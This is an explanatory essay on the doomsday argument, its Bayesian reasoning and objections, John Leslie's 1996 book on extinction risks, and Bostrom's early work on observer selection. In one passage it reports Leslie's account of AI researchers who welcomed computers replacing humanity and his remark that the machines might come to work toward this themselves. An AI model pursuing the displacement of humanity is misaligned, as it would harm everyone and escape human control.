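# The Doomsday Argument and the Founding of Existential-Risk Studies

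## The doomsday argument and the field it is said to have helped found

The doomsday argument uses probability to reason about how long humanity will last. The argument holds that our early place in the order of human births is evidence that the total number of humans will be small, so extinction soon is more likely than the known dangers alone would suggest. Philosophers and physicists have disputed it since the 1980s and still disagree about what, if anything, is wrong with it. Existential-risk studies, which dates from the early 2000s, is the academic study of human extinction and other disasters that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Some of the same people have worked on both, which is one reason to ask whether the argument helped to bring the field about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, was already writing about the doomsday argument in 1996, before his 2002 paper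 gave the field its central concept.

### Two urns

*Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (Bostrom, 1996) introduces the idea with an example of two urns. One holds ten balls and the other a million, and the balls in each are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A player who does not know which urn is which draws a ball at random from the left one and gets number 7. The player must then judge whether the left urn holds ten balls or a million.

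Bayes' theorem gives the answer. Take the probability of each hypothesis before the draw (the prior), multiply it by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. What comes out is the posterior, the probability after the evidence. Here the priors are one half each. The chance of drawing ball 7 is 1 in 10 from the small urn and 1 in 1,000,000 from the large one, so:

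P(small urn, given ball 7) = (1/2 × 1/10) ÷ (1/2 × 1/10 + 1/2 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.99999

The player should be almost certain that the urn is the small one. That near-certainty comes from the ratio between the two chances, 100,000 to 1, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio.

People often object that every particular number is improbable. Ball 7 had only a one-in-a-million chance of coming out of the large urn, but so did ball 412,806, and nobody would take that as a sign of a small urn. Bostrom replies that improbability alone doesn't change the odds. Ball 7 changes them because it is much more likely to come out of the small urn than the large one. Ball 412,806 could not have come out of the small urn, so drawing it would have shown that the urn was the large one.

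### From balls to people

In the doomsday argument, the urns correspond to two possible histories of the human race, and the balls to people in order of birth. A person's birth rank is their position in the sequence of all humans ever born. Bostrom puts it at about sixty billion for people alive now, and other estimates are as high as a hundred billion. The exact figure doesn't affect the result as long as it is lower than the total number of people in either history.

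Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of a book on reasoning about observers, works through a case with two totals. Either there will have been 200 billion humans when the last one dies, or there will have been 200 trillion. Suppose that ordinary evidence about wars, plagues, asteroids and dangerous technology makes the small total 5 per cent likely and the large one 95 per cent likely. If we treat our birth rank as a random draw from all the ranks there will ever be, the chance of having any particular one is 1 in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and 1 in 200 trillion on the second. That is a likelihood ratio of 1,000. Then:

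P(200 billion, given our rank) = (0.05 × 1/200 billion) ÷ (0.05 × 1/200 billion + 0.95 × 1/200 trillion)

Multiplying top and bottom by 200 billion gives 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.00095), which is about 0.98. The rise in the probability of an early end from 5 per cent to 98 per cent is called the doomsday shift.

The shift changes the probability of each total but gives no date, and the result depends on a person's prior. Olum (2000) points out in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that, with these totals, anyone whose prior for the small one is well above 1 in 1,000 ends up nearly certain of it. A prior of exactly 1 in 1,000 becomes about even odds, and a prior of 1 in a million becomes about 1 in 1,000, so someone who starts there can still expect a long future.

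One objection to treating a birth as a random draw is that nobody pulled us out of anything and we have always known roughly when we live. Bostrom answers with a thought experiment from the philosopher John Leslie. Imagine a person in an isolation chamber who has forgotten their birth rank and considers the two totals equally likely. If they learned that their rank was above 200 billion, the small total would be impossible. So if they learn that it is below 200 billion, the small total must become more probable, because their beliefs would be inconsistent if learning this could lower its probability but never raise it. Bostrom thinks the argument applies to us even though we were never in such a chamber, as long as we haven't already taken our birth rank into account, and most people who think about the future of humanity have not. This reasoning shows that the small total becomes more probable,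 but not by how much. The factor of 1,000 comes from the further assumption that every rank was equally likely to be ours.

Considering only two possible totals is also a great simplification, and it can exaggerate the result. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* reworks the calculation, starting from uncertainty about how often species like ours end early. When early and late ends are equally likely overall, the simple calculation gives a probability of 1000/1001, or 99.9 per cent, for an early end. If instead every possible frequency of early ends, from never to always, is equally credible, the figure is about 86 per cent. If middling frequencies are more credible than extreme ones, it can be as low as 66 per cent. The argument still makes an early end more likely, but how much more depends on an assumption about these frequencies that the urn example leaves out.

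### Carter, Leslie and Gott

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived the argument in the early 1980s but never published on it. Leslie, who had only heard rumours of Carter's version, set it out in print in 1989 and became its most persistent defender. In *The end is nigh* (1996), a newspaper article, he wrote that it had helped to move his own estimate of the chance of extinction within five centuries from about 5 per cent to 40 per cent. Another astrophysicist, J. Richard Gott, reached a version independently and published it in *Nature* in 1993. Gott assumes that we observe a thing at a random moment in its existence. There is then a 95 per cent chance that the moment falls outside the first and last 2.5 per cent of its span, in which case the thing will last for another one thirty-ninth to thirty-nine times its present age. For a species 200,000 years old, this gives between 5,100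 and 7.8 million more years. Bostrom objects that Gott leaves out everything else we know. Someone plotting to blow up Stonehenge, for example, should not forecast its future from its age. Leslie's version includes a prior probability of extinction, so ordinary evidence about nuclear weapons or pandemics still counts. Most of the later debate is about Leslie's version.

### Random among whom?

The premise behind the factor of 1,000 is called the self-sampling assumption, or SSA. *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom's 2002 book, says that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all the observers in one's reference class. This is hard to deny in a simple case. *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument*, a short introduction, describes a hundred people in a hundred cubicles, where ninety cubicles are blue on the outside and ten are red. Each person has to guess the colour of their own cubicle. It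 seems right to guess blue with 90 per cent confidence, and if everyone bets on blue, ninety people will win.

The *Primer* then numbers the cubicles and has a coin toss decide whether there will be people in all hundred or only in the first ten. Someone who finds themselves in cubicle 7 should, by the same assumption, become about 91 per cent confident that there are only ten people. This is a bigger step than it looks, because the size of the population is now in doubt, whereas in the coloured cubicles everybody knows how many people exist and is unsure only which of them they are. The doomsday argument also involves a population of unknown size, and many people who accept the answer about colours balk at the answer about numbers.

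The reference class is the set of observers from which one treats oneself as a random sample. Bostrom showed in 1996 that it can be too wide. Nobody can draw conclusions from being an early member of the class of oaks-or-humans, because nobody could have turned out to be an oak. The class can also be too narrow. Everyone comes very early among the humans born on or after their own birthday, but nothing follows from that about when the species will end. Many cases between these extremes are disputed, including the earliest humans, any very different descendants we may have, and machines that think.

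Olum gives an example of how much the answer can depend on the choice of reference class. A coin toss produces either ten humans in ten rooms, or ten humans and then 990 chimpanzees in a thousand rooms. A human in one of the first ten rooms wants to know how the coin fell. The self-sampling assumption gives the small group a probability of 99 per cent if chimpanzees belong in the reference class, and 50 per cent if they do not. Olum finds it absurd that the answer should depend on the mental powers of chimpanzees when the person asking already knows they are human. The same difficulty affects forecasts about humanity. If our descendants soon become so different that they fall outside our reference class, a small total number of humans is compatible with a very long future for those descendants.

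### The assumption that cancels the shift

The best-known objection to the conclusion accepts every step so far and adds the self-indication assumption (SIA), which holds that one's own existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. On this view, a world with a thousand times as many people has a thousand times as many places in which one might have found oneself. The physicist Dennis Dieks made an objection of this kind in 1992, and Bostrom later named the assumption.

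The new step multiplies each prior by the number of people on that hypothesis, before anyone considers their birth rank. With the numbers used above, the large total has a thousand times as many people, so odds of 19 to 1 in its favour become 19,000 to 1. Birth rank then favours the small total by a factor of 1,000, which returns the odds to 19 to 1.

| | 200 billion humans | 200 trillion humans |
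|---|---|---|
| Ordinary estimate | 5% | 95% |
| After adding the self-indication assumption | about 0.005% | about 99.995% |
| After taking birth rank into account | 5% | 95% |

The cancellation is exact for any pair of totals above our rank, since the calculation first multiplies by the number of people and then divides by it. A person who accepts both assumptions therefore estimates the same risk of extinction as they would have without the argument. That estimate may still be high, but it has to come from evidence about the dangers themselves.

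It is harder to decide whether to accept the self-indication assumption. Olum illustrates the disagreement with two experiments. In both, a coin toss decides whether ten people or a thousand go into numbered rooms. In the first, the experimenter picks the subjects at random from a huge waiting pool, so being picked is evidence for the larger group. Finding a low room number then brings the odds back to even. In the second, one particular subject is guaranteed a place. That subject learns nothing from being there, and on finding a low room number should be 99 per cent confident of the smaller group. Olum thinks our existence resembles the random pick, because only a few of the people in the rooms can have a guaranteed place, while the doomsday reasoning is supposed to be open to all of them. Defenders of the doomsday argument reply that merely possible people are not waiting in any pool. Bostrom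 rejects the self-indication assumption, although he also thinks the doomsday argument fails.

### Four ways to help found a field

In *Ripples on the great sea of life*, a history of existential-risk studies, Beard and Torres (2020) trace worries about human extinction back to the nineteenth century. They date the field itself to the two decades before they wrote, when existential risk became a formal concept. Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life or to cause a permanent and drastic loss of its potential. By then the doomsday argument had been in print for thirteen years. The claim that it "helped to found" the field could mean at least four things, which call for different kinds of evidence.

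The claim could mean that the argument gave people a reason to study extinction. Someone who hears that the danger may be far greater than it looks might well decide to spend a career on it. The *Primer* encourages this response. It denies that the argument makes effort pointless, because any work that lowers the ordinary risk also lowers the final figure. That is true, though in the example above the improvement is modest at first, since halving the ordinary estimate from 5 to 2.5 per cent lowers the final figure only from about 98 to 96 per cent. This claim about motives needs testimony from the people concerned, and it could be true even if the argument is unsound.

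A second meaning is that researchers took the shifted probability, or something like it, as their estimate of how much danger humanity is in. The evidence would be published estimates and how researchers arrived at them. This is the only one of the four meanings for which the argument's soundness matters directly, because anyone who accepts the self-indication assumption has no shifted probability to use.

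The contribution could instead be a method. To judge the doomsday argument, philosophers had to work out general rules for evidence that is subject to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only observers who exist can collect the evidence. Such effects also arise in problems that don't involve birth ranks. For instance, no generation can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Methods for handling such problems could be useful even to people who think the doomsday argument is mistaken. To show that the argument contributed in this way, one would have to find later research on actual risks that uses these methods.

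Finally, the argument may have brought together the people who built the field. Nearly everyone thinks it is wrong, but they disagree about how to refute it, so it gives physicists, philosophers and amateurs on mailing lists something to argue about. The evidence for this would be biographical: who read whom, where they met, and what they later worked on together.

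## John Leslie's The End of the World, 1996

Leslie came to the subject of extinction through cosmology and the philosophy of religion. His 1979 book *Value and Existence* defended the theory that the cosmos might exist because it ought to. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's biography *John Leslie*, that work led him to take an interest in fine-tuning, the puzzle of why the basic constants of physics have values that allow life. One possible answer is that very many universes exist and observers can only find themselves in one that allows life. Leslie then applied the same reasoning to time. Observers are more likely to find themselves at times when observers are common, so anyone who expects humans to fill the galaxy has to wonder why they were born before that happened.

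*The End of the World* (March 1996) puts this argument beside a long survey of things that might kill us all. Leslie seems to have had this pairing in mind from the start. His 1989 paper on the subject, "Risking the World's End", appeared in the bulletin of the Canadian Nuclear Society, whose readers were probably more interested in risk than in the philosophy of birth order. Kopf, Krtouš and Page, three physicists at the University of Alberta, had argued about the subject with Leslie at length. *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, their 1994 paper, lists a work in progress by him with the same title as his 1989 paper, and this was most likely the book. *Risking human extinction* (Leslie, 1999) still presented the argument together with much the same list of threats.

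It makes sense to keep the two together because the doomsday argument only revises a probability, so it needs one to start from. In "Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument", another chapter of his 2002 book, Bostrom says that the only legitimate source for this starting probability is an empirical assessment of the threats to human survival. Leslie attempts such an assessment in his first three chapters.

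### War, pollution and disease

The first chapter covers dangers that most readers already knew about. The engineer Ronald Bracewell repeated the list in his review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996): nuclear, biological and chemical war, the destruction of the ozone layer, the greenhouse effect, pollution and disease. Any of these could be terrible without ending the species. Humans would die out only if people in the most remote places died too, so the risk of extinction depends largely on whether a disaster could reach them.

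Leslie often describes how a threat could cause disaster. In the newspaper article published a month before the book, he imagines an aggressor that vaccinates its own population and then spreads an engineered disease, only for the vaccine to fail. He worries about ozone loss less because of human sunburn than because it could harm the plankton on which much other life depends. He fears that greenhouse warming could start a loop in which warmer land and seabeds release methane, which causes more warming and so more methane. He complains that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had rejected the worst-case estimates to reach a consensus that would sway politicians. Bracewell, who had wondered whether the emptier parts of the world would offer a refuge from pollution, credits the book with showing that some of the effects are global.

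Not every example Leslie gives is enough to show a risk of extinction. When the viral disease myxomatosis first reached Australia, it killed all but two in every thousand infected rabbits, and Leslie asks whether something like that might soon hit us. Even if all of the about 5.7 billion people alive in 1996 had caught such a disease, more than eleven million would have survived. Extinction could still follow if the survivors were too scattered or too dependent on a collapsed economy, but that takes a further argument. Leslie does worry about combinations of this kind, and suggests that warming, ozone loss, chemical poisoning, habitat destruction and reliance on a few crop species might together cause an environmental collapse that none of them would cause alone.

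### Other dangers

The second chapter covers risks that Leslie thinks people often fail to recognise. The natural ones include volcanic eruptions, asteroids and comets, a nearby supernova, and an extreme ice age caused by the solar system's passage through an interstellar cloud. The human-made ones include genetic engineering, nanotechnology, computers, high-energy physics and an unwillingness to have children. Leslie also lists annihilation by extraterrestrials. He ends both the natural and human-made halves of the list with "something-we-know-not-what", a sensible addition, since a list drawn up in 1900 would have missed most of the human-made dangers.

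Leslie takes the risks of physics experiments more seriously than most people did at the time. One worry is that a particle accelerator could produce a lump of quark matter, an exotic dense substance, that would convert everything it touched into more quark matter until it had consumed the Earth. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays have struck the atmosphere for billions of years and would already have caused such a disaster if it were possible. Leslie replies that cosmic rays would make only minute lumps high in the air, which might decay before they met enough ordinary matter to grow. He admits, however, that physicists expect quark matter to repel ordinary matter.

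The other worry is that empty space may be unstable. Some theories describe a field that fills all of space and behaves like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hillside. A violent enough shove would knock it over the edge. A small region would then drop into a lower state and grow at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. On Leslie's account, not even head-on collisions between cosmic rays have reached the energies this would take, so they don't show that such energies are safe, and some physicists thought that experiments might reach them within two centuries. Reilly (1998), a lawyer who reviewed the book in *The Long View*, called this the most intriguing of the technological dangers and also a pretty clearly imaginary one.

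Leslie's example of a biological danger is a modified organism that reproduces well enough to crowd out everything else. The equivalent in nanotechnology is "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves without limit, but he puts that two or three centuries away. He thinks ordinary computers are the more pressing danger, because they help to control nuclear weapons and run information systems that could break down catastrophically. The philosopher Quentin Smith criticised this part of the book, and he reports in *John Leslie, The End Of The World* (1998) that Leslie replied by pointing to forecasts about the year-2000 bug. In the most extreme forecasts, 45,000 mainframes would crash and whole societies would be paralysed, but nothing of the kind happened.

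Leslie also discusses the deliberate replacement of humanity by computers. He reports that people working on artificial intelligence often expected computers to overtake humans during the coming century. Several thought it might be good if computers replaced all of us, since the machines could be happier, longer-lived and smarter. At least one had announced that he was working towards this, and Leslie adds that the computers might soon be working towards it themselves. Leslie objects that nobody knows whether a computer, however clever, would be conscious. If it were not, it would have no life worth living, and a universe full of such machines would contain nothing of value to make up for the loss of humanity.

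### Adding up the risks

The third chapter discusses how to judge these risks, but Leslie declines to combine them mathematically, on the ground that the total "cannot possibly exceed 100 per cent". Bracewell found this exasperating after so much talk of risk assessment. Actuaries routinely combine several causes of death, and the result never exceeds 100 per cent because they multiply the chances of surviving each cause instead of adding the chances of dying. For example, ten independent dangers that each have a 0.5 per cent chance of ending humanity within five centuries give a combined risk of 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9 per cent.

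That is close to Leslie's own figure of 5 per cent, which he calls a "guesstimate" but not an arbitrary one. A better defence of leaving out the calculation would be that the dangers are not independent. War makes disease more likely, and several kinds of environmental damage worsen each other. An actuary can measure such links from past deaths, but nobody has a record of past human extinctions. So Bracewell is right about the method, though following it would probably have made the guesses look more scientific without making them more accurate.

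A 5 per cent risk over five centuries amounts to about 1 in 10,000 per year if it is spread evenly. After applying the doomsday argument, Leslie reached figures of 30 and 40 per cent, which amount to about 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 1,000 per year.

### Why prolong human history?

Leslie thought that a surprising number of philosophers did not mind whether the human race continues. His book has a separate heading for "risks from philosophy", which in Bracewell's copy includes threats associated with religions, Schopenhauer's pessimism, negative utilitarianism and the prisoner's dilemma. Negative utilitarianism is the view that our duty is to reduce suffering, not to increase happiness. Since every human population will contain some unhappy people, a strict believer could conclude that it would be better to have no people at all.

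A more common view does harm less directly. Leslie says many philosophers now think that ethics exists only to keep the peace among the living. On such a theory, people who never exist have no right to be born, so nobody has a complaint if we lose the ozone layer and there are no future generations. Reilly reports that the book singles out John Rawls for attack, whose *A Theory of Justice* bases ethics on fairness. Fairness requires us to treat people equally, but it does not imply that a large population is better than a small one, or even that a small one is better than none.

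Leslie believes that good lives make the world better and that their absence would be a loss, even if no one were left to complain. Reilly describes this as an objective form of utilitarianism, which fits with the Platonism of the earlier books. If more good lives always make the world better, then an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a much smaller population of very happy people. Philosophers call this well-known difficulty the repugnant conclusion. In *Doom soon?* (1997), a critical notice otherwise sympathetic to the book's main line, Tännsjö complained that Leslie had neglected it. The complaint is fair, but it applies to a full theory of how many people there should be. Someone can reject the repugnant conclusion and still think it would be a tragedy if there were no one.

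Leslie calls some philosophical opinions dangerous, though he half-jokingly adds "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". Reilly brings out the serious point that survival may depend on decisions that require sacrifices now, such as restructuring economies to limit warming, even if extinction is not the most likely outcome. Survival could also depend on family size. Leslie calculated that with Germany's birth rate the human race would be extinct by 2400, and under a theory that gives no weight to future people, nobody has a reason to have more children for the sake of the species. The link between opinion and danger is closest in the case of the AI researchers, who were acting on the philosophical opinions that machines could have worthwhile lives and that it does not matter whether humans are the ones who have them.

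### From 5 per cent to 30 or 40

Chapters 5 and 6 present and defend the doomsday argument. Carter did not choose the name and objected to the word "doom"; Leslie told Kopf and colleagues that the physicist Frank Tipler had come up with it. Leslie's version relies heavily on lotteries. Reilly retells one in which you think it 98 per cent likely that a thousand people have entered a draw and 2 per cent likely that only ten have. Your ticket then comes out among the first three. That was a hundred times more likely with ten entrants, so the probability of ten entrants rises from 2 per cent to 67 per cent.

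The newspaper article applies the same reasoning to humanity. Leslie says that the argument raised the estimated risk of extinction within five centuries from about 5 per cent to 40 per cent. This changes the odds from 1:19 to 2:3, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 13. But the population shares he gives a few paragraphs later differ by much more than a factor of 13. If humans die out soon, roughly one in ten of all the people who ever lived are alive now. If they last for many more centuries or colonise the galaxy, the share may be one in 10,000, or less than one in ten million. The table shows how each ratio would change a starting estimate of 5 per cent.

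| Where the ratio comes from | Likelihood ratio | 5 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by the book's estimate | about 8 | 30% |
| Implied by the article's estimate | about 13 | 40% |
| The lottery example | 100 | 84% |
| One in ten against one in 10,000 | 1,000 | 98% |
| One in ten against one in ten million | 1,000,000 | 99.998% |

The book's estimate of the extinction risk is lower than the article's. Bracewell quotes Leslie as inclined to say that the chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries is "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which later writers often restate as a 30 per cent risk. But "perhaps as high as" makes 30 per cent the low end of a range of risks, so it doesn't contradict the article's 40 per cent.

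Leslie explained to Smith in private correspondence why both figures are so far below 98 per cent. The estimate was 5 per cent before the doomsday argument and 30 per cent after it. Smith reports that it was no higher because Leslie believed that the universe may well be indeterministic to a significant extent. The article does not mention this, so its readers saw the estimate rise from 5 to 40 per cent without learning why it rose no further.

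The urn shows why indeterminism might matter. When a player draws ball 7, the urn already contains either ten balls or a million, and the draw is evidence about which. If the world is deterministic, the total number of humans is likewise already fixed, though nobody knows it. If it is not, there may be no settled total yet for our birth rank to be evidence about. Suppose humanity will end if a fair, truly random coin lands heads tomorrow. Applied mechanically, the doomsday calculation would lead us to expect heads, because we would then be less unusually early among all humans. Most people find it hard to believe that our birth rank could help predict a fair coin toss, and Leslie's qualification lets him avoid that conclusion.

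This is a large concession. In his 1999 article, Leslie speaks of accepting the argument "in a weakened form" for this reason, and says that humans may well have a good chance of surviving the next five centuries. In *Infinitely long afterlives and the doomsday argument* (2008), he suggests that in a non-deterministic world the argument might not support a strongly pessimistic conclusion at all. He was defending immortality there, which the argument seems to threaten because someone with an endless afterlife ahead of them would be extraordinarily early in it. The qualification also affects some dangers more than others. The argument keeps its full force for an asteroid already on course to hit us, because the impact is settled. It has less force for a nuclear war if it is still undecided whether some future government will start one. Wars and technological accidents take up much of Leslie's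 survey.

The qualification doesn't determine a figure, though. If the argument has either its full force, giving 98 per cent, or none, leaving 5 per cent, a crude average reaches 30 per cent when full force gets a weight of about 27 per cent, and 40 per cent when it gets about 38. Leslie's belief that the world "may well be" indeterministic is compatible with either weight and with many others, so the final estimates are judgements rather than results of Bayes' theorem.

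Someone could also reach a lower figure without appealing to indeterminism, by asking what the alternative to early extinction is. A steady population of six billion people who each live for eighty years would have 75 million births a year, so it would take about 800,000 years for people alive today to become one in 10,000 of all humans. A future of nine or ten thousand years would give a ratio close to 13. Leslie's ratio of 1,000 therefore compares early extinction with an extremely long future and leaves out the possibilities in between. Kopf and colleagues show how much this matters by supposing that the prior probability of a total of N humans falls off as N to the power −s. If s is above 2, we should expect an early end with or without the doomsday argument. If s is below 1, the expected total remains far above the present one even after the argument is applied. The argument makes the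 difference between expecting a long future and expecting a short one only when s is between 1 and 2.

Leslie used the doomsday argument to estimate how much danger humanity is in, which few others have done so openly. But he arrived at his figure by weakening the argument until he could believe the result.

### Testing the argument

Leslie answers a long series of objections. One is that a Roman could have reasoned the same way and would have been wrong. Reilly gives the reply that the Roman's position would have been unlikely, but also early, and that the population explosion of the last two centuries has changed the odds for us. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom answers a similar objection, about a Cro-Magnon, by pointing out that if everybody who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of humans, 90 per cent of them will be right.

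Leslie was more relaxed about the reference class than later writers, and thought that perhaps little depended on it. *The Doomsday Argument* quotes the book as saying that we could count descendants with three arms or "godlike intelligence" as human or not, as we liked. The choice only determines whose survival we are asking about. In any case, Leslie expected the next few centuries to be heavily populated if nothing went wrong, and saw little chance in that time of transferring human thought to machines in a way that would make people call them human. Bostrom objects that many people who had thought seriously about the question expected machines with human-level thought within the first half of the twenty-first century.

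The choice of reference class affects how the doomsday argument applies to the danger that machines will replace us. If conscious machines took over and multiplied, and if they belong in our reference class, we would be very early observers in a long history, and the doomsday argument would make that future less likely. If the machines don't belong in the class, the same future counts as an early end, and the argument makes it more likely. Leslie's doubts about machine consciousness therefore explain why replacement would be a tragedy and help to justify leaving the machines out of the count.

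### Greenberg's two conditions

Mark Greenberg made the most thorough attack on the book in a 1999 review for the London Review of Books. He called the argument a "probabilistic illusion" produced by vague talk about being typical. He pointed out that the urn calculation has nothing to do with whether 3 is an early number. In a fair draw from a hundred balls, ball 3 is exactly as likely as ball 46. Drawing ball 3 is evidence for an urn with few balls because each ball in such an urn has a better chance of being drawn, and this holds only under two conditions.

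The draw has to be random. If balls 11 to 100 are heavier and always sink out of reach, then ball 3 is as likely to come from the large urn as from the small one, and drawing it is no evidence for either. The ball also has to be one that would certainly have been in the small urn. Suppose the small urn contains ten balls picked at random from those numbered 1 to 100. Ball 3 has a one-in-ten chance of being there, and a one-in-ten chance of coming out if it is. Its chance of being drawn is therefore 1 in 100, the same as from an urn with all hundred balls.

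Greenberg argues that human beings cannot meet both conditions at once. The short history might contain 100 billion humans and the long one 100 trillion. If you had an equal chance of being any of the 100 trillion people in the long history, you had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of existing in the short one. Your chance of existing in the short history with your present birth rank is then 1/1,000 × 1/100 billion, or 1 in 100 trillion, the same as in the long history. Alternatively, the first 100 billion people might be the same individuals in both histories, with the long one adding others after them. You were then certain to be among the first 100 billion on either hypothesis, so finding yourself there favours neither.

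In Greenberg's view, betting doesn't rescue the argument, because a proportion in a population is not the same as a probability for each member. Florida could have a higher annual death rate than Georgia even if it were safer at every age, because a larger share of its residents are old.

Leslie's best reply to the dilemma is that we already know we exist. The relevant probability is therefore that of finding oneself in the twentieth century given that one was born human, not that of a particular person being born. He had made the same point in 1992 against people who said that a longer history offers more chances of being born. Kopf and colleagues quote his reply that it seems wrong to treat ourselves as if we had once been "immaterial souls" hoping for bodies. This argument deals with the first half of the dilemma, which in effect relies on the self-indication assumption.

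Greenberg had put the question to Leslie in a public exchange and was not satisfied with the answer. If you could not have been born at any other time, he says, then calling it unlikely that you are "exceptionally early" just means that a long human future is unlikely, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Bostrom's answer is better than Leslie's. The self-sampling assumption only tells you how to distribute your beliefs, so it does not matter whether you could have been a sixteenth-century human.

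Bostrom rejects two of Greenberg's other points. Greenberg says that we are necessarily alive when we consider our place in history, so people at other times were never candidates for the random selection. Bostrom agrees that you must be alive when you are thinking, but replies that you can still be mistaken or ignorant about what time it is. Greenberg also says that anyone at any date stands in the same relation to "Doom Soon" and "Doom Delayed", because those labels are relative to the speaker's date. That problem goes away if the hypotheses are fixed totals of humans, such as 200 billion and 200 trillion.

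Greenberg's remaining criticism is a serious one for the book. He shows that neither the urn analogy nor a general preference for seeing oneself as typical is enough to establish the conclusion. The argument needs something like the self-sampling assumption, which needs its own defence. Leslie had a similar intuition and supported it with dozens of analogies, but Greenberg is right that the analogies assume the randomness they are supposed to justify.

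### Nuclear revenge

The last chapter returns to decisions. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, yet if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Rival powers deciding whether to arm can face this dilemma. Nuclear retaliation raises a related problem, because threatening it may prevent an attack, but carrying out the threat after an attack protects nobody and could kill people who would otherwise have survived. Reilly lists the choice to answer a first strike with a second among the decisions that could determine whether humanity survives. Leslie counts the prisoner's dilemma among the risks from philosophy, which makes sense because leaders who learn that betrayal is the only rational choice may be more inclined to betray.

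According to Bostrom's *The Doomsday Argument*, Leslie hoped that people who came to think the risks were greater would do more about them rather than despair. They might push for nuclear disarmament, set up a warning system for asteroids, take more care with high-energy physics and prepare for weapons based on nanotechnology, all of which could appeal to someone who had never heard of birth ranks.

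### What the reviewers made of it

Many readers separated the survey of risks from the doomsday argument. Bracewell called the two survey chapters "a substantial resource" with references for further study, but attacked the reasoning about observers as weak and untestable. In May 1996 Quill and Quire's review of *The End of the World* found Leslie most accessible on the risks, praised the detailed information about false alarms in military warning systems, and judged that the doomsday argument took up disproportionate space. Tännsjö sympathised with the book's main thrust but did not find the argument convincing.

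Reilly thought most of the survey derivative, with disasters "piled on without much attention to order or plausibility", and judged the ethics by far the most valuable part. Greenberg had little interest in the dangers and thought the book worth discussing mainly for the mistake he believed it made about probability. The doomsday argument also had admirers. The philosopher Antony Flew, whose review Smith quotes, considered it "manifestly valid" and saw no need to say more. The Toronto writer Richard Lubbock, in *The Odds on Doomsday*, credited Leslie with taking the end of the world out of "flimsy eschatological fantasy" and treating it with logic and numbers, so that people could act on it.

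Routledge's page for *The End of the World* calls the book the first comprehensive survey of its kind and puts the doomsday argument at the center of the book's case. The reviews suggest that the survey and the ethics could persuade readers whom the doomsday argument did not. Bracewell is the clearest example. After disputing Leslie's theoretical arguments for several paragraphs, he concluded that it was pointless to care whether they were convincing, because population growth was already leading to local collapses and somebody needed to build the institutions to deal with it.

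## Bostrom's path from the doomsday argument to a theory of observers, 1996 to 2003

Bostrom was in his early twenties when Leslie's book came out, and he soon wrote about its central argument. His *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* is dated 1996, though he kept revising it for at least another year. In it he writes little about the threats that fill Leslie's first three chapters. Bostrom thinks Leslie has answered most of the objections to the doomsday argument, and he concentrates on three problems he considers still open: whether it matters if other intelligent species exist, which reference class to use, and whether one's own existence is evidence of a large population. Working on them led him over the next seven years to a general theory of evidence about observers, and to the view that the doomsday argument is inconclusive.

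### Four buildings

In the main thought experiment of the *Investigations*, an experimenter places 303 unconscious volunteers in four buildings of a hundred floors each. Three buildings have one person on every floor, and the fourth has one on each of its lowest three floors. A four-sided die then selects a building, and everyone in it wakes up. The chance that the die has selected a full building is 75 per cent.

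Suppose that an outside observer draws a name at random from the list of people in the selected building and learns that this person is on the second floor. In a full building the chance of drawing that person was 1 in 100, and in the nearly empty one it was 1 in 3. So:

P(full building, given floor 2) = (0.75 × 1/100) ÷ (0.75 × 1/100 + 0.25 × 1/3) ≈ 0.08

This is the doomsday calculation with floors in place of birth ranks. Someone who wakes up inside the building should reason differently, because being awake is evidence that the building is full. Of the 303 volunteers, 300 are in full buildings, and each volunteer had the same one-in-four chance of being woken, so a person who wakes should be 99 per cent confident of being in a full building. If they then look out of a window and see that they are on the second floor, their confidence should fall to 75 per cent, since nine of the twelve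 people on the lowest three floors are in full buildings.

Bostrom supports the 75 per cent figure with a bet. The experimenter will pay each person on a low floor $100 if the building is nearly empty, and each will pay the experimenter $1,000 if it is full. (The paper reverses these terms, but its profit figure fits only this version.) Anyone who believes the 8 per cent figure will find the bet slightly favourable. Over four typical days, nine people will lose $1,000 each and three will win $100 each, so the experimenter will make $8,700.

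Bostrom at first used the example to refute Leslie, but he later decided that the refutation did not work. It seems to work because the volunteers' evidence from waking up and their evidence from the low floor cancel out, and we are inside the human species just as they are inside the building.

### People who exist in any case

Leslie accepted the comparison with the buildings provided the experimenter runs the experiment only once. Bostrom explains the reason with another example, in which God tosses a coin in an empty universe and creates ten people if it lands heads and one if it lands tails. Leslie holds that anyone created should consider heads and tails equally likely, because the people who would have existed on the other outcome are merely possible and cannot find themselves anywhere. But if God tosses the coin a thousand times, there will be about 5,000 people in groups of ten and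 500 on their own. They are all real, so Leslie agrees that any one of them probably belongs to a group of ten.

Bostrom found that what matters is the number of outsiders, his term for people who exist whatever the outcome, and not the number of tosses. Suppose that a thousand people already exist and a single toss adds ten more if it lands heads or one more if it lands tails. If you learn that you are one of the people the toss created, you should favour heads by about ten to one, because such people make up about 1 per cent of the population after heads and 0.1 per cent after tails. The four buildings stand on an Earth with about six billion outsiders, so the volunteers are right to settle on 75 per cent. Their case does not show what we should think if humans are the only observers in the universe.

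Bostrom derives a formula for any number of tosses and outsiders. For one toss, let F be the smaller possible population, M the larger one and R the number of outsiders. Learning that you belong to this population and are among its first F members multiplies the odds on the larger total by (F + R) ÷ (M + R). If there are no outsiders and the totals are 200 billion and 200 trillion, the multiplier is 1/1,000, which is the full doomsday shift. A single alien civilisation of 200 trillion would raise the multiplier to about a half. With millions of them, it would be almost 1 and the shift would practically disappear.

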